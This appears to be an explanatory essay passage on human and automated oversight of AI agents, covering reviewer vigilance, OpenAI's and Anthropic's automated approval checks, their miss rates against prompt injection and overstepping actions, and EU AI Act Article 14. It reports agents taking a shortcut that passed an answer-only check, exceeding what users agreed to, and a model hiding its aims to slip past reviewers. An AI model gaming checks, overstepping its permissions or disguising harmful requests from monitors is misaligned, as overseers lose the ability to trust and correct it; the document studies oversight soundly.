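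Checking only the answer is quicker but can miss a serious fault. In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged those across the group, but it used one fly to stand in for all of them. That fly happened to move at nearly the average speed, so the result fell within the accepted range. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had done the work.

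Passi and Singh want organisations to arrange for such reviews before anything goes wrong. A company that buys an agent should insist on access to the logs and the right to an independent assessment. It should decide what counts as an incident and who may stop the agent, cancel its passwords or order a rerun. Those people need time and training for the job. Otherwise, the user takes the blame and becomes what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

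Spreading the work over more people can also make each of them less careful. Suppose one reviewer finds 80 percent of errors and a colleague then finds half of the rest, so together they miss 10 percent. If the first reviewer relies on her colleague and finds only 60 percent, they miss 20 percent, as many as she would have missed alone. Something similar may have happened with the managers in the study by Wiles and colleagues who found fewer errors and asked for more additional reviews.

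Passi and Singh's proposal partly addresses this by giving particular people the authority to act. Their fieldwork wasn't designed to test whether a named duty keeps reviewers alert, which would take an experiment. But some of their measures don't depend on alertness. If a company has decided in advance who can cancel an agent's passwords, it will lose less time when someone finally notices a problem.

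### Handing approvals to another model

OpenAI and Anthropic have moved routine approvals away from the user, arguing that constant prompts make people less safe because users stop reading them or switch them off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had let its coding agent, Codex, run any command beginning with "python". The 1,053 testers in Anthropic's experiment performed poorly, which supports the same argument.

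In Codex's Auto-review mode, the agent works freely inside a sandbox and needs a separate agent's approval for anything outside it. OpenAI separates the two because an agent trained to finish tasks may treat approval as an obstacle. In OpenAI's illustration, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stay inside the sandbox. The reviewer approves 713 of the other 720 and refuses 7. The agent finds a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and asks the user about the other 3. The user answers 3 questions instead of 720, in line with OpenAI's estimate that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often.

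On synthetic test cases, the reviewer refused 90.3 percent of actions that went beyond what the user wanted and 99.3 percent of the main kinds of prompt-injection attack. Including destructive deletions and data tampering lowers the prompt-injection figure to 90.2 percent, although OpenAI says most of the extra misses weren't serious. OpenAI also checked that the reviewer wouldn't get in users' way, and found that it approved 99.1 percent of actions that users had approved. But Trębacz and colleagues also say that users approve commands they don't fully understand, so perhaps the reviewer should have refused some of those actions.

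Anthropic's automated check for Claude Code has two stages. A fast filter errs towards blocking, and a slower stage reconsiders whatever the filter flags. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decisions. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that the check blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 percent.

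These figures include the false-alarm rate that Anthropic left out of its comparison with the testers. Blocking 83 percent of dangerous actions and 0.4 percent of harmless ones gives a discrimination score of about 3.6. The testers' score would be about 0.8 if they refused harmless commands as often as ordinary users refuse prompts. The comparison is rough, because the two sets of dangerous actions differ and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the check's miss rate on synthetic attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that the automated check is better than those testers at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones, and doesn't just refuse more.

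In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed change hasn't necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says it hasn't found a rewording of the check's instructions that fixes this without doing more harm than good. It also concedes the automated check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every prompt carefully.

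Automated approval also means the overseer sees less of the work. If only 3 actions in 10,000 reach her, they are likely to be unusual, and she has to judge them without having followed the rest. She also sees fewer of the agent's near misses. In the spacecraft experiment, people learned to watch for failures by seeing the aid fail.

Neither company's reviewer is designed to catch the change to the payroll function. Anthropic's check lets edits inside the project through without review, because people can inspect them later through version control. Codex's sandbox also permits edits in folders the user has opened to it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its aims could do harm inside the sandbox, where its actions aren't reviewed, or make a harmful request look harmless.

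Anthropic advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A developer can do this only if she knows such a change is coming, and in auto mode the program may go ahead without pausing for her approval. She can make it pause by writing a permission rule for the live database, since most permission rules still apply in auto mode.

The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Mitchell and colleagues also want automatic checks wherever no judgement is needed, and firm limits on what an agent may do without approval. The disagreement is about how people will use the attention that approval prompts used to take. Users already push back on plans far more often than on single commands, so a developer freed from prompts might read plans and finished changes more closely. But the developer might instead start more agents. The share of dangerous commands that a reviewer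 blocks doesn't show which of these happens. To find out, researchers would have to plant errors in the work of people with and without automated approval and count how many remain in the finished product.

### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

European law will soon require human oversight of some AI systems. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to sort job applications, so it probably wouldn't apply to an agent that fixes invoices. The duty falls mainly on the system's supplier, which must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary of the Act, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, and stay alert to overreliance and automation bias (the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong). They must also be able to intervene,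 and to disregard, override or reverse the output.

The duty was due to take effect for many high-risk systems in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed it. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

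Suppliers can meet some of these requirements with ordinary engineering, for example by providing a stop button that works from a phone and a reliable way to restore deleted data. The requirement that people be aware of automation bias is harder to meet. In the spacecraft experiment, most of the students who had only been warned that the aid could fail still missed its first failure. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and that training or instructions can't prevent it. Training can still make errors less common, but practising with failures helped only with the kind of failure that people had practised on.

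Whether anyone can meet the duty therefore depends on what staying alert means. A short course would be enough if an overseer only has to know that the bias exists, though the experiments suggest that it would do little good. If she has to catch the errors that the bias would make her miss, no supplier can guarantee that through design alone. The trials suggest that people catch such errors best when they have practised on similar failures and when checking takes little enough effort that they can do it.

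A supplier trying to comply could also make oversight worse. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested looks like the kind of help the law calls for, yet it left people more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether overseers can realistically do what is expected of them. A regulator could test this by having suppliers plant errors in realistic work and report how many errors the overseers catch and how much sound work they reject.
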